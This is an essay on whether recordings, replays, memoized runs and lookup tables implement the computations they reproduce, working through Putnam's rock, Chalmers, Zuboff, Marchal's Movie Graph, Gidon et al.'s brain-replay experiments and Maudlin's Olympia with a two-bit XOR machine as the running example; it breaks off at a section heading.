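# Whether recordings, replays and lookup tables run the computation they reproduce

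## What does it mean for a physical system to run a computation?

A computation, in the mathematical sense, is an abstract object consisting of a set of formal states and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. Computers, and perhaps brains, are physical systems that run computations. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and a computation it runs *implementation*. Engineers rarely need a theory of implementation, because they build machines to a design and can check the wiring. A theory becomes necessary when a machine reproduces the course or the results of a computation by some easier method.

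Suppose a computer works through a long calculation and writes the contents of its memory to a log after every step. Later, a second device reads the log and sets its own memory to each entry in turn. Both memories go through the same sequence of patterns, but the first machine produced each pattern by applying a rule to the one before it, while the second copied each pattern from the log. Did the second device run the calculation again? The same question arises for a program that fetches results it saved earlier, and for one that only looks up answers in an enormous table.

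Most of the literature comes from the philosophy of mind, where the answer might determine whether a replay of a thinking brain would think. But whether a computation is running is a separate question from whether anything is conscious, and someone can have a firm view on the first without having any view on the second.

### A machine with two bits

The arguments are easier to check on a machine small enough to follow by hand. This one has two bits, a and b. At each step, the new a is the old b, and the new b is the old a XOR the old b, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The machine has only four states, so the whole rule fits in a small table.

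| State (a, b) | Next state |
|---|---|
| (0,1) | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | (0,1) |
| (0,0) | (0,0) |

From (0,1) the machine goes round a cycle of three states forever and never reaches (0,0). From (0,0) it never leaves.

The two-bit machine could be built as a box with two lamps, for a and b, and some wiring and an XOR gate that reset the lamps at every tick of a clock. Saying that this box implements the machine requires a *mapping*, an assignment of physical states to formal states. Here a lit lamp maps to 1 and a dark lamp to 0. Jacques Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* starts from a definition in which each physical state maps to at most one formal state, and some may map to none. Many slightly different brightnesses can therefore count as "lit", and a lamp with a blown filament can map to no formal state. A *run* is one passage of an implementing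 system through the states that follow from a given start and input. An *instance* is one physical occurrence of a run, so two such boxes, both starting at (0,1), give two instances.

Under these definitions, whether a system runs a computation depends entirely on whether it implements that computation. A system that does not implement it is not running it, however closely their states match.

Suppose we log the lamps for an hour, then use a tape player to drive the lamps of a second box from the log. If both boxes start together, their lamps agree at every tick. Now suppose someone forces all the lamps dark, which puts both boxes in (0,0). The first box stays dark, but the second lights up again at the next tick with the next entry on the tape.

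The forced state can also be one that the cycle includes. Suppose both boxes show (0,1) and someone switches both to (1,0). The first box goes on to (0,1), as the rule prescribes, and the second goes to (1,1), because that is the next entry on its tape. Unlike the taped box, the first box has *counterfactual sensitivity*, meaning that it would have gone on correctly had its state or input been different. The lamps don't reveal this difference unless someone interferes, and much of the dispute is about whether a difference of that kind can matter.

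### Putnam's rock

The most permissive view of implementation counts the tape as running the computation. Philosophers call this view the simple mapping account and trace it to Hilary Putnam's papers from the 1960s. *Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives it two conditions. There must be a mapping from physical states (or groups of them) to formal states. And for every formal transition from one state to another, if the system is in a physical state that maps to the first, it must then go into one that maps to the second.

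The "if" in the second clause is the material conditional, which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. A system therefore automatically satisfies any transition whose starting state never occurs. The taped box never enters (0,0) on its own, so it automatically satisfies the bottom row of the table, and it satisfies the other three rows at every tick.

Unfortunately, a rock also passes this test. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton, meaning every machine with finitely many states. His main proof covers automata without input or output, such as the two-bit machine. He assumes that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, and that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice because outside radiation and gravity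 constantly disturb it.

Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Let s1 be the group of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the group for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Because the rock never repeats itself, the groups do not overlap. Putnam's own example was an automaton that alternates between two states, but the recipe works just as well on the two-bit machine:

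- "s1 or s4 or s7" maps to (0,1)
- "s2 or s5" maps to (1,1)
- "s3 or s6" maps to (1,0)

Under this mapping, the rock's states match the automaton's cycle exactly for seven minutes. Grouping the rock's states over the same seven minutes in other ways gives any number of other automata.

Shagrir (2022) points out in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that, if Putnam's argument works, a rock runs both the slow and the fast algorithms for factoring numbers at the same time, so computer scientists' work on finding better algorithms would be redundant. Putnam used the argument against the theory that having a mind is a matter of implementing the right automaton. On that theory rocks would have minds, and he took this as a reason to give it up.

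Shagrir breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that a structure-preserving mapping exists between every physical object and every automaton, and the second is that such a mapping is enough for implementation. Most critics leave the first premise largely unchallenged and dispute the second.

Some philosophers object that the groups are artificial, because s1, s4 and s7 have nothing in common except that Putnam grouped them. Peter Godfrey-Smith, for example, has argued that the physical states in a group must resemble one another. David Chalmers chose not to rely on this objection in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. He also rejected the objection that Putnam's states change with time, since the clock times are used only to pick the states out.

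### Transitions that never happen

Chalmers's own objection is that "if the system is in a state that maps to P, it goes on to a state that maps to Q" should be a strong conditional, not a material one. It must hold however the system comes to be in the first state. The rock fails this requirement in two ways.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, with successive temperatures standing for 0, 1, 0, 1. These transitions are unreliable, because a rock at the first temperature in the evening may well cool instead. Putnam had argued that each state of his system determines the next, but his proof relies on the outside conditions during the later interval as well as the earlier one. Chalmers calls this illegitimate, and he seems right, because anyone with enough information about what happens to the rock at 12:03 can work out its state then without knowing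 its earlier state.

The other failure concerns transitions that don't occur in the run. No state of the rock maps to (0,0), so nothing in the rock corresponds to the rule that (0,0) is followed by (0,0). Chalmers says Putnam has matched only a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on one particular run. He therefore changes the definition so that the mapping must cover all the formal states, and for every transition from P to Q in the specification, being in a state that maps to P must cause the system to enter a state that maps to Q.

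A recording fails to run the computation for much the same reason as a rock, although a good tape player moves from one entry to the next far more reliably, even when conditions around it change. Chalmers remarks in passing that a videotape of his life might go through every state he did and still not be a cognitive system, because cognition requires at least the possibility of working in more than one way.

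The best reason to think a trace is not enough for a computation is that one trace can belong to several different computations. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, gives a minimal example in which one program applies the instruction OR to two registers and another applies AND. Whenever both registers hold the same value, the two instructions leave the machine in the same state. The programs are still different, because they would have given different results if the registers had differed.

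The two-bit machine has a twin of this sort, which has a NAND gate in place of the XOR gate. A NAND gate gives 0 only when both bits are 1. The two gates agree on (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0), so the new machine goes through the same cycle. They differ only at (0,0), where the NAND machine moves to (0,1) and the XOR machine stays. A tape of the cycle therefore fits both machines equally well. Calling it a tape of the XOR machine because an XOR machine produced it describes only the tape's origin, since a NAND machine would have produced an identical log that would drive the lamps in the same way.

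So matching the actual states is not enough to make a system run one computation rather than another. It is less clear whether Chalmers has replaced this criterion with the right one. Putnam had already objected, in the body of his book, that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers fairly replies that his conditionals require only that the transition be lawful, so they do not depend on which possibilities are closest to the actual one. A gravitational force that appeared only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, for example, would not count as a law.

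Bishop's objection in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) is harder to answer, and it grants most of what Chalmers says. Bishop drops the claim that every open system implements every automaton. He argues only that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of a given automaton as it executes a given program on a given input. From this he concludes that feelings and visual experiences can never be explained functionally. That conclusion follows only if the trace is all that could matter to an experience, and the argument doesn't undermine Chalmers's definition of implementation. But Chalmers still has to explain why transitions that never occur should affect what anyone feels. He conceded in a note that this worry, which he knew from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, needed separate treatment.

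Chalmers himself showed that any system containing a clock and a dial still satisfies the revised definition for every automaton without input, so he went on to definitions whose states have separate parts. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reviews a recent book that proposes a further condition, under which each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the formal state it maps to. Putnam's rock fails this condition as well, because one can tell which minute it is from the rock but not from the formal state (0,1).

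### The cases in dispute

The systems people disagree about fall between the box with the XOR gate and the rock. Each reproduces a computation's states or outputs, and most skip some of the work of computing them.

| Case | Where the next state or output comes from | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The next entry in a stored sequence | The states, in order | The rule, and all dependence on the current state or input |
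| Re-execution | The rule, working on the current state and on stored inputs | The states, the rule and counterfactual sensitivity | Only the live source of the inputs |
| Re-run with memoization | A saved result if one exists, and otherwise the rule | The results of each subcomputation, and counterfactual sensitivity | The work inside any subcomputation that an earlier step has done |
| Transition table | The table row for the current state and input | The step-by-step states and counterfactual sensitivity | The parts that worked out the next state |
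| History table | The table row for the whole sequence of inputs so far | The right output for every sequence of inputs in the table | The intermediate states and the steps between them |

A *degenerate instance* is a system that matches a run's states or outputs but lacks some of the structure that produced them. Despite the name, it may or may not be an instance of the computation.

Recording and re-execution are easy to confuse because both use stored material and can produce the same sequence of states. A re-execution computes the states again from stored inputs, whereas a recording stores the states themselves. Standish comes close to equating the two. He notes that a program run again on the same input goes through the same register states, then adds that a playback of those states would be physically indistinguishable from the original computation. This is true of the registers but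 hard to accept for the machine as a whole, since the original computation sends current through an XOR gate, while the playback moves a tape past a reading head.

Memoization is a common programming technique in which a program stores the result of a subcomputation and fetches it when the same subcomputation comes up again. Suppose the two-bit machine completes its cycle once and saves the three results. On a second run, it fetches every result and the XOR gate does nothing. But the gate is still connected, and if someone forces the lamps to (0,0), which has no saved result, it will produce the next state correctly. The second run looks much like a recording in what actually happens, but like the original in how it would respond to interference.

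The transition table and the history table differ enormously in size once the machine takes input. Suppose the two-bit machine has a button that makes it skip a step, and its only output is lamp b. A transition table then needs eight rows, one for each of the four states with the button up and one for each with it down. Those eight rows cover a run of any length. A history table has to list every possible sequence of presses and non-presses from a fixed starting state, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 rows for ten ticks and more than two million for twenty. It also contains nothing that corresponds to lamp a, which is not part of the output.

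Chalmers gives an example that shows how much we can miss by looking only at outputs. One automaton outputs zero whatever it receives. Another receives a number, exhaustively checks whether it is prime, and then outputs zero in either case. Their outputs are the same for every possible input, so a history table for one is also a history table for the other. Telling the XOR and NAND machines apart required a forced state, but no input can tell these two automata apart.

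### Two theses about minds

*Computationalism* is the view that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. Chalmers named it the "thesis of computational sufficiency" in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. Mallah's version leaves open whether the right computation brings a mind with it inevitably or because of some law of nature. Standish states a stronger view, that minds are nothing but computational processes, and illustrates it with a parable he credits to Bruno Marchal. A doctor offers to replace a patient's cancerous brain with a computer whose program copies the old brain's connections, and a patient who expects to survive the operation is a computationalist. The weaker sufficiency thesis implies that a recording of a brain's computation has a mind if the recording implements that computation. It does not rule out that a recording that fails to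 implement the computation has a mind for some other reason.

*Supervenience on activity* is the thesis that a system's physical activity during a period fixes what the system experiences in that period. (One thing supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does.) Maudlin, in *Computation and Consciousness*, supports the thesis by noting that experiences occur at particular times. If someone has a toothache at 12:05, the natural explanation is that it depends on what the brain is doing at 12:05. Two systems with exactly the same physical activity during a period should then have the same experiences in that period, if they have any. This alone does not make a recording conscious, because the lamps of the taped box do what the original lamps did, but the rest of the box does something else.

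Many people find both theses plausible, but they are in tension once Chalmers's requirement is added. On his definition, which computation a system runs depends partly on what it would do in states it never enters. On Maudlin's thesis, a part that does nothing during a toothache has no bearing on the toothache. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, summarizes the difficulty by saying that consciousness supervenes on activity and computation on structure. Maudlin uses this tension to argue against computationalism. He imagines a machine, Olympia, that does almost nothing except replay a run while its spare machinery stands idle.

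## Does playing back a recording run the computation again?

Without its spare machinery, Olympia is a plain recording. An arm moves along a row of water troughs, filling some and emptying others in a fixed order, whatever the troughs contain. Maudlin says that if the arm computes anything, it computes a constant function, one that gives the same output for every input. Chalmers and most others who discuss such devices agree that they don't run the original computation. Philosophers still disagree about whether a replayed brain would have the original experience, and they argue about it with thought experiments in which someone gradually turns a working brain into a playback of its own activity. These thought experiments also help with the narrower question of whether a playback runs the computation, because they show which change turns a run into a recording.

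### A brain that fires on schedule

Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) is about a man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends keep his brain alive in a bath and use electrodes to give it the firing patterns that go with pleasant experiences. They believe that the pattern of firing determines what he experiences. One night a drunken watchman stumbles against the bath and splits the brain into its two halves.

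The friends first plan to join the halves with wires, so that impulses can cross as before. Someone points out that the wires would delay the impulses slightly and garble the pattern, and radio has the same fault. A man named Bert then suggests fitting each half with an "impulse cartridge", which plays in the impulses that half would have received from the other, at exactly the right moments. This solves the timing problem because impulses no longer have to travel between the halves, but it also means that neither half has any effect on the other.

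After that there seems to be no reason to keep the halves in the same laboratory, or even to run them on the same day. Over the next thousand years the project divides the brain further, until every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. A worrier called Cassander, and later others like him, object that one of the dropped conditions might have been essential: the closeness of the parts, their causal connection or their timing. The others always ask what difference this could make to the neurons. They add that the man would report the experience himself if someone attached a mouth to the brain.

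The project collapses when an attendant named Spoilar follows this reasoning further. If a fresh neuron does as well as the old one, one neuron can stand in for all others of its type. If order and timing don't matter either, one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough to produce every possible experience, and the neurons in any ordinary head already fire that much. Spoilar then realizes that he has lost his reasons for believing in brains at all, because if so little is needed, he would have his present experiences whatever else was true of the world.

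Putnam's rock has much the same problem. Once we may collect firings from anywhere and call them a pattern, every pattern turns up everywhere.

Maudlin discusses the story in a long footnote and thinks a computationalist can easily escape it. A program specifies how states depend on one another. In the whole brain, it may be true that neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not. Once B has a cartridge, it fires whether or not A does, so the dependence is gone and the program is no longer running. He adds that a neuron has its place in a pattern of activity only because of its role among the other neurons. No neuron in the scattered brain has such a role, so on his view the project has not even preserved the pattern.

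This is convincing for the scattered brain, but the computation stops in stages. After the first split, each half still works through its own connections (apart from whatever the electrodes impose), and it would respond correctly if its cartridge held different impulses. So each half runs its own share of the computation again, using stored inputs instead of live ones, although the computation of the whole brain has stopped.

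The same thing can happen to the two-bit machine. Suppose lamp a is in one room, lamp b and the XOR gate are in another, and a log of an earlier run supplies each room with the other lamp's values. If someone switches lamp b, the gate combines b's new value with the logged value of a and gives the correct result. But if someone switches lamp a, nothing changes in the other room, so the two-bit machine as a whole isn't running even though the XOR gate is. As Zuboff's scientists keep cutting up the brain, the pieces that still compute get smaller, until at most single neurons are computing.

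### The filmed graph

In 1988, Bruno Marchal presented a related argument in French, *l'argument du graphe filmé*, usually called the Movie Graph Argument in English. Standish sets it out in English. Marchal imagines that a computation that has an experience runs on a network of simple elements embedded in a glass plate. The elements exchange light instead of the impulses that neurons exchange, so a camera can film the network's activity. He then imagines dismantling the network.

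| What happens | Premise |
|---|---|
| The network runs and has an experience. | Computationalism: the right computation is enough, whatever the material. |
| A camera films the network's activity. | Filming does not disturb the network, and the film captures everything relevant. |
| Someone cuts the links a few at a time, and projects the film onto the elements so that each one still becomes active on time. | Supervenience on activity: the same activity brings the same experience. |
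| Someone takes the plate away and leaves the projector running. | A part that has no effect on the rest of the process makes no difference to the experience. |
| Someone switches off the projector's lamp, while the film keeps moving. | The same premise, applied to light that no longer falls on anything relevant. |
| The film lies still and an observer moves past it. | Motion is relative, so it can't matter which of the two is moving. |

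By the end of the argument, the film has an experience if and only if an observer is moving past it, which is absurd. Marchal also describes a version in which someone lays the film out on a large table and an observer runs alongside it, seeing the frames in their original order.

Bruno Marchal concludes that computationalism and supervenience on physical activity can't both be true. Writing on an internet mailing list, Marchal (2015) says that Maudlin reached the same conclusion but leans towards abandoning computationalism, while he himself keeps it and leans towards abandoning materialism.

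Marchal's reasons for that choice come from a larger argument, and the filmed graph is its last step. The earlier steps concern a program called the universal dovetailer, which runs every possible program by doing a little of each in turn. If computationalism is true and the universe is large enough to run the dovetailer, Marchal argues, every possible experience occurs somewhere in it, and what we observe depends on the mathematics of computation and not on any particular hardware. Standish explains that Marchal needs the filmed graph for universes too small to run the dovetailer. On its own, the filmed graph at most forces a choice between two theses, and one can avoid that choice by rejecting any of several premises.

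Anyone who thinks that a computation requires causal links between its parts will reject the argument at the step where those links are cut. On this view, the elements still become active in the right order, but the network's computation has stopped, so a computationalist has no reason to expect the experience to continue. This is compatible with experience supervening on physical activity, because the activity has changed too, with light now coming from a projector instead of passing from element to element.

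Bruce Kellett, in the same exchange, objects at a later step in the argument. He accepts that the projection preserves the experience but denies that it makes anything physical redundant, because the film and projector are physical devices that replace the damaged network, much as an artificial brain would replace a diseased one. The only difference he sees is that the artificial brain could respond to other inputs, whereas the film holds just one experience. Standish replies that he also doesn't find a conscious film obviously absurd at this point.

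Kellett's objection is strongest against removing the plate. The plate has no effect on the film, but the projector is still exciting the plate's elements in the original pattern. Anyone who thinks the experience depends on that activity should expect the experience to end when the plate is removed. Supervenience on activity doesn't imply that a part can be removed just because nothing else depends on it. A radio's loudspeaker also has almost no effect on the receiver, but removing it stops the music.

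The final steps require the reader to accept even more. Someone who runs past frames lying on a table sees one picture after another, but nothing in the film changes from one state to the next. A person who believed that the succession of states mattered therefore has no reason to accept the still film as a substitute.

Marchal and Kellett hardly disagree about whether the film runs the network's computation. Marchal's argument requires that it doesn't, because otherwise a computationalist could accept that the film has the experience and explain this by the computation. Kellett grants that the film couldn't respond to different inputs, but defends the claim that it has the experience.

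### Light from two sources

A later variant of the filmed graph is meant to remove the physical difference between the run and the playback. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three neighbours are on now, stays as it is if exactly two are, and is off otherwise. A large enough grid of this kind can carry out any computation, including one that emulates a brain, if such a computation exists.

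Each cell that is on gives off light, which its neighbours detect. Normally it gives off four times as much as they need. For the playback, the cells give off only twice the necessary amount, and a projector showing a film of the same run adds the same amount. The neighbours therefore receive as much light as before, and either source would be enough by itself. The cells take a reading only after the light from both sources has fully mixed. Since photons of the same wavelength are identical, it makes no sense to ask which of them carried the signal.

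The cells now apply the same rule to the same light in both conditions, so it seems arbitrary to say that the grid computes when the projector is off but not when it is on. The variant is used to argue that a purely computational account of consciousness is inadequate, since one can blur the line between computation and recording as much as one likes without changing how the cells work.

But the test for the two-bit machine still distinguishes running with the projector from running without it. Suppose a cell goes dark when it should be on. Without the projector, its neighbours respond to the failure, but with it they behave as if the cell were lit. (If darkness alone stands for "off", the projector can't hide a cell that lights up when it should be off, because it can only add light. A second colour for "off" would fix this.) Each cell still runs its own small rule, but in the playback the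 cells no longer depend on one another, as happened with Zuboff's neurons.

So the variant doesn't turn a recording into a run, but it does show how little of the difference between them has to appear in what actually happens. Although the projector is there and the cells give off half as much light, neither changes what any cell receives or does as long as no cell fails.

### Replaying a participant's brain

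Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, turned Zuboff's story into an experiment based on existing laboratory techniques. A participant sees a green light and presses a button when she consciously perceives it, while experimenters record every action potential in her brain (the electrical spikes neurons use to signal to each other). They then play the spikes back into the same neurons with a voltage clamp, a device that holds a neuron at a chosen voltage by injecting current. Physiologists have replayed a recorded spike into one side of a squid's giant synapse, and the cell on the other side responded almost exactly as it had to the original. Doing this with a whole brain is a very long way off. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues could cite had 65,536 channels, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

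The experiment tests the working hypothesis that action potentials cause consciousness. It has three steps, and the question at each is whether the participant still sees green. In the first, the brain is intact, but the clamps override any influence the neurons would have on one another. In the second, the experimenters use light to block all the synapses. In the third, they cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and continue replaying its activity, first with the tissue in its original place and then at a distance.

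Each answer has a cost:

- Someone who says that the experience ends with the first replay has to give up the hypothesis, because the spikes are the same as before.
- Someone who says that it ends when the synapses are blocked must explain why that matters, given that the synapses already had no influence on the firing. Perhaps the chemistry at the synapse is important in itself.
- Someone who says that it ends with the surgery must explain what a scalpel does that blocking the synapses didn't do. If it ends only when the tissue moves away, distance matters, and then one might wonder whether the size of a brain does too.
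- Someone who says that it never ends must accept further cuts, and finally a conscious person whose neurons lie scattered about the world.

The participant presses the button in every case, because the replay also drives her motor neurons. Her report is therefore part of the recording, like the mouth's report in Zuboff's story, and can't be evidence for either answer.

The network stops applying its rule at the first step, because no neuron can influence any other, even though all the wiring is still in place. Blocking the synapses and cutting the tissue make this easier to see but don't change the computation any further.

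Gidon and colleagues also ask what existing theories of consciousness imply. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's parts can affect one another, which implies that the participant loses consciousness at the first step. Theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field allow consciousness to survive until the surgery changes the field's shape. Gidon and colleagues find nothing in several other theories that would end it at any step. One is global neuronal workspace theory, on which we are conscious of information that the brain broadcasts widely among its regions. The researchers argue that this theory doesn't rule out a conscious replay, because the replay reproduces the whole pattern of broadcasting.

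That reading seems too generous to the replay. Broadcasting information means making it available for other regions to use, and under the clamps no region can use what another sends. The replay therefore reproduces the firing that normally accompanies a broadcast without broadcasting anything. In *How much can we change the causality of the brain* (2022), a blog post about a preprint with a very similar thought experiment, SelfAwarePatterns also doubts that the thought experiment challenges the major theories.

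If a replay is unconscious, researchers could use one to study the brain activity of an animal in agony without hurting it; otherwise, they would be putting the animal through the agony again. Visual prosthetics might provide some evidence. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind patients see. If consciousness requires neurons to affect one another, as some theories hold, adding more electrodes should at some point make these patients' vision worse. The present successes don't tell us much about a full replay, because the patient's other neurons can still respond to the ones the electrodes drive.

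### A replay that injects no current

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) used a second version to challenge computationalism directly. They simulated a "brain" of five neurons with two inputs. Green light switches on both inputs and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on at most one input, and then only one neuron fires. They recorded the response to green light and replayed it in two ways.

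Their feedforward replay writes the recorded voltage into every neuron regardless of what the neuron is doing, so it is a recording in the ordinary sense. Their feedback replay uses a clamp that compares each neuron's voltage with the recording from moment to moment and injects current only to correct a difference. When they showed the simulated subject red light during the replay of the green-light recording, the clamp supplied the missing input to one neuron, and all five fired. When they showed it green light, the clamp injected no current because the neurons' activity already matched the recording.

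In that last case the neurons make one another fire just as they would with the clamp switched off. If the light had been red, the clamp would have forced them to fire as they do for green. Gidon and colleagues call the device a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that it reduces the computation to one fixed sequence, so a computationalist must say that it alters or abolishes the experience, even though it leaves the activity unchanged. In 2022 they had seen no conflict between functionalist theories and a conscious replay. Their newer reading better fits theories that define a mind by how its states depend on one another.

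Whether the computation stops is less clear, because it depends on what counts as the system. If the system includes both the neurons and the clamp, it responds the same way whatever the light, so it fails Chalmers's definition. If the system is just the neurons, they still have all their connections, and the clamp is an outside device that could interfere with them. Gidon and colleagues reply that the clamp only looks external. Showing the subject another colour would reveal that the clamp has made some states unreachable, and they take this to show that the functional organization has changed.

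But suppose a clerk is adding up a column of figures while a supervisor waits to overwrite any total that differs from yesterday's. The figures are the same as yesterday's, so the supervisor never steps in. The office can give only one answer, but the clerk has surely done the addition. Gidon and colleagues mention a similar thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones has decided to commit an immoral act and an implant would force him to do it if he changed his mind. He doesn't change his mind, the implant stays idle, and Frankfurt holds him responsible. The idle clamp likewise seems to leave the neurons' computation unchanged.

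A clamp that injects no current during a replay may also exist only in simulations. Living neurons are noisy, and Gidon and colleagues accept that a replay in living tissue would have to cancel the new noise and restore the recorded noise. A clamp on a real brain would therefore inject small currents nearly all the time.

They contrast the clamp with glasses that make everything look green. The glasses can also lead to the same activity whatever the scene, but they leave the computation intact, because the brain would still respond properly to any other input that got through. A re-execution also leaves the computation intact in this way.

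### Activity, origins and links

One argument that a replayed brain would have the original experience comes from anaesthesia. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to computational theories of consciousness, takes the argument from Klein. Anaesthetics presumably work by silencing neurons that would otherwise have fired, and silencing neurons that would not have fired anyway should make no difference to the patient. Experience therefore seems to depend on what the brain does, not on what it would have done. Gidon and colleagues add that a heart whose cells replayed recorded contractions would still pump blood, and a stomach treated the same way would still digest food. It would be odd if the brain were the only organ where the cause of the activity mattered.

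Besides pumping, a heart beats faster when its owner runs, but a replayed heart wouldn't. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like the pumping or the adjustment. Computation is like the adjustment, because a system computes only if its next state depends on its present one. The case for activity may be a good one for experience, but it gives little support to the claim that the replay computes. Anyone who says the replay computes because the right states occur in the right order has to accept the simple mapping account, and with it the conclusion that the rock computes too.

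Standish bases a different answer on where the film came from. Someone had to run the network to film it. If the experience had been different, the film would have been different, so there is a real connection between them. But the experience belongs to the original run, and projecting the film at another time and place doesn't make the experience happen then and there. On the mailing list, he said Marchal's mistake was to assume that repeating a sequence of physical states produces another conscious moment. This fits how we treat other recordings, since we don't think that showing a film of a wedding marries the couple again.

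Standish acknowledged that random motions of molecules might produce the same recording by chance, with no original run for it to point back to. He thought intuition could no longer help in that case. He may be right about experience, but the case is easy for computation. A chance recording applies no rule, just like a recording of an original run, so neither one runs a computation.

His claim about repetition also applies to re-executions, since they repeat the same states. If repeating states never adds a conscious moment, then running the computation a second time adds none. Someone who accepts this should still count two instances of the computation, because each run applied the rule at every step, whether on one system or two.

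The remaining answer is that a run needs working causal links between its parts. Critics object that whether a computation is running now would then depend on things that never happen. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) partly meets this objection by requiring that any part which would have changed the later course, had it been different, also be at work in the actual run. Its example is a register that the system reads and writes at every step. The original two-bit box meets this condition because the gate reads lamp b at every tick and uses its value. In the taped box, nothing reads lamp b. Switching the lamp by hand shows that the link is missing, but it is missing from what actually happens at every tick, whether or not anyone touches the lamp.

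This is the most promising explanation of why a recording isn't a run, and it doesn't rely on events that never occur. But it may not tell us which computation a system is running. To distinguish the XOR machine from its NAND twin, we still have to ask what would happen at (0,0), and Maudlin designed Olympia so that every such answer depends on parts that never move.

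## Can parts that never move decide whether a computation is running?

Maudlin designed Olympia to show that a computational theory of consciousness conflicts with what we believe about brains. He sets out three claims and argues that they can't all be true:

- *Sufficiency.* For every kind of conscious state, such as a toothache, there is some program, some starting data and some finite sequence of steps such that any machine that takes those steps by running that program on that data has the conscious state while it does so.
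- *Necessity.* A system can have a conscious state only if it is describable as a computer performing some nontrivial computation.
- *Supervenience on activity.* The same physical activity brings the same experiences, if it brings any.

Sufficiency is computationalism applied to particular experiences. Maudlin includes necessity because computation could hardly explain toothaches if a system with no interesting computational structure could have one. He doesn't define "nontrivial", but he needs only one clear case of a trivial computation. He infers from supervenience that an inert object can't create or remove an experience in a system it doesn't interact with.

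Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018) that Maudlin assumes suitable counterfactual requirements already stop rocks from implementing everything, so Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on Putnam's rock. He then asks what those requirements commit us to. He also declines to argue that a computer made of windmills and old beer cans is too silly to have feelings, since he finds it just as mysterious that neurons have them.

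### Building Olympia

Maudlin states the argument in terms of Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. Its program is a table with an entry for each combination of internal state and symbol the head might read. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next internal state.

Maudlin asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" To run a program on a given tape, a machine must go through the right internal states, and its head must visit the right cells in order and change them where the program requires. The machine must also be counterfactually sensitive, meaning that it would still have followed the program if the run had gone differently. The possible departures from the actual run multiply with every step, so one might expect any machine that could handle them all to be very active.

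He rules out in advance tricks such as calling a rock's first minute on a table one state and its second minute the next. The machine's states must be physically meaningful, each cell must store its 0 or 1 in its own physical condition, and the machine's state must be defined without referring to the contents of the tape.

The construction starts from Klara, an ordinary computer that runs the program. Maudlin imagines Klara as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system, though any other design would work. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling or draining it.

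Suppose someone records which troughs Klara visits during one run of the program, then puts the troughs in that order and gives Klara a map of the changes. A trough that Klara visited at two different steps becomes two troughs, joined by a pipe so that they always match. On the rearranged tape, Klara moves one trough to the right at every step, although it may still do a huge amount of work to determine each move.

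A much simpler machine can make the same changes to the troughs. An armature travels along the row with a hose. Where the recorded run drained a trough, the armature strikes a rod that pulls the plug. Where the run filled one, water flows in from the hose, and elsewhere a barrier diverts the water. This is the bare recording that Maudlin says computes at most a constant function. Strictly, some troughs keep their starting contents, but Maudlin notes that extra rods and open hoses would fix that. By the necessity condition, the armature alone can't have a toothache.

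Maudlin then adds the machinery that makes the whole device sensitive to its tape. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the level the water had on the recorded run when the armature arrived. The armature opens the latch as it arrives and closes it before changing the water. If the water is at that level, the float stays where it is. Otherwise the float rises or falls and pulls a chain.

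If the steps of the recorded run are numbered from 0 to N, Olympia also needs N + 2 copies of Klara. The copy at the first trough is frozen in Klara's state at step 0, the next in Klara's state at step 1, and so on. A wooden block between the gears keeps each copy still, and the chain from the float at the copy's trough can pull the block out. The last copy is frozen at step N + 1 and starts when the armature reaches the end of the row, so that the program can continue after the recorded part. A return chain stops the armature as soon as any copy starts.

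| Part of Olympia | On the recorded tape | If a trough holds the wrong bit |
|---|---|---|
| Armature | Travels the whole row, filling and draining | Stops at that trough |
| Latches | Open and close as the armature passes | Do the same up to that trough |
| Floats | Stay still | One moves and pulls its chain |
| Copies of Klara | Stay frozen until the armature finishes | One starts and takes over |
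| Return chain | Hangs slack until the armature finishes | Stops the armature |

This works because a Turing machine's next step depends only on its internal state and the cell it is reading, so a wrong bit further along the tape makes no difference until the machine reaches it. When the armature reaches the first wrong trough, all the earlier steps have been correct, so the copy at that trough is already in the state Klara would have been in. This is also why Olympia needs a separate copy for each step.

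Maudlin then defines Olympia as being in a given state of the program if either a running copy of Klara is in that state or the armature is passing the trough where Klara was in that state on the recorded run. Under this definition, Olympia goes through the right states and changes the tape correctly whatever the tape contains. Maudlin holds that having a program is just having these dispositions, so Olympia has Klara's program.

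### A toothache that depends on a rusty chain

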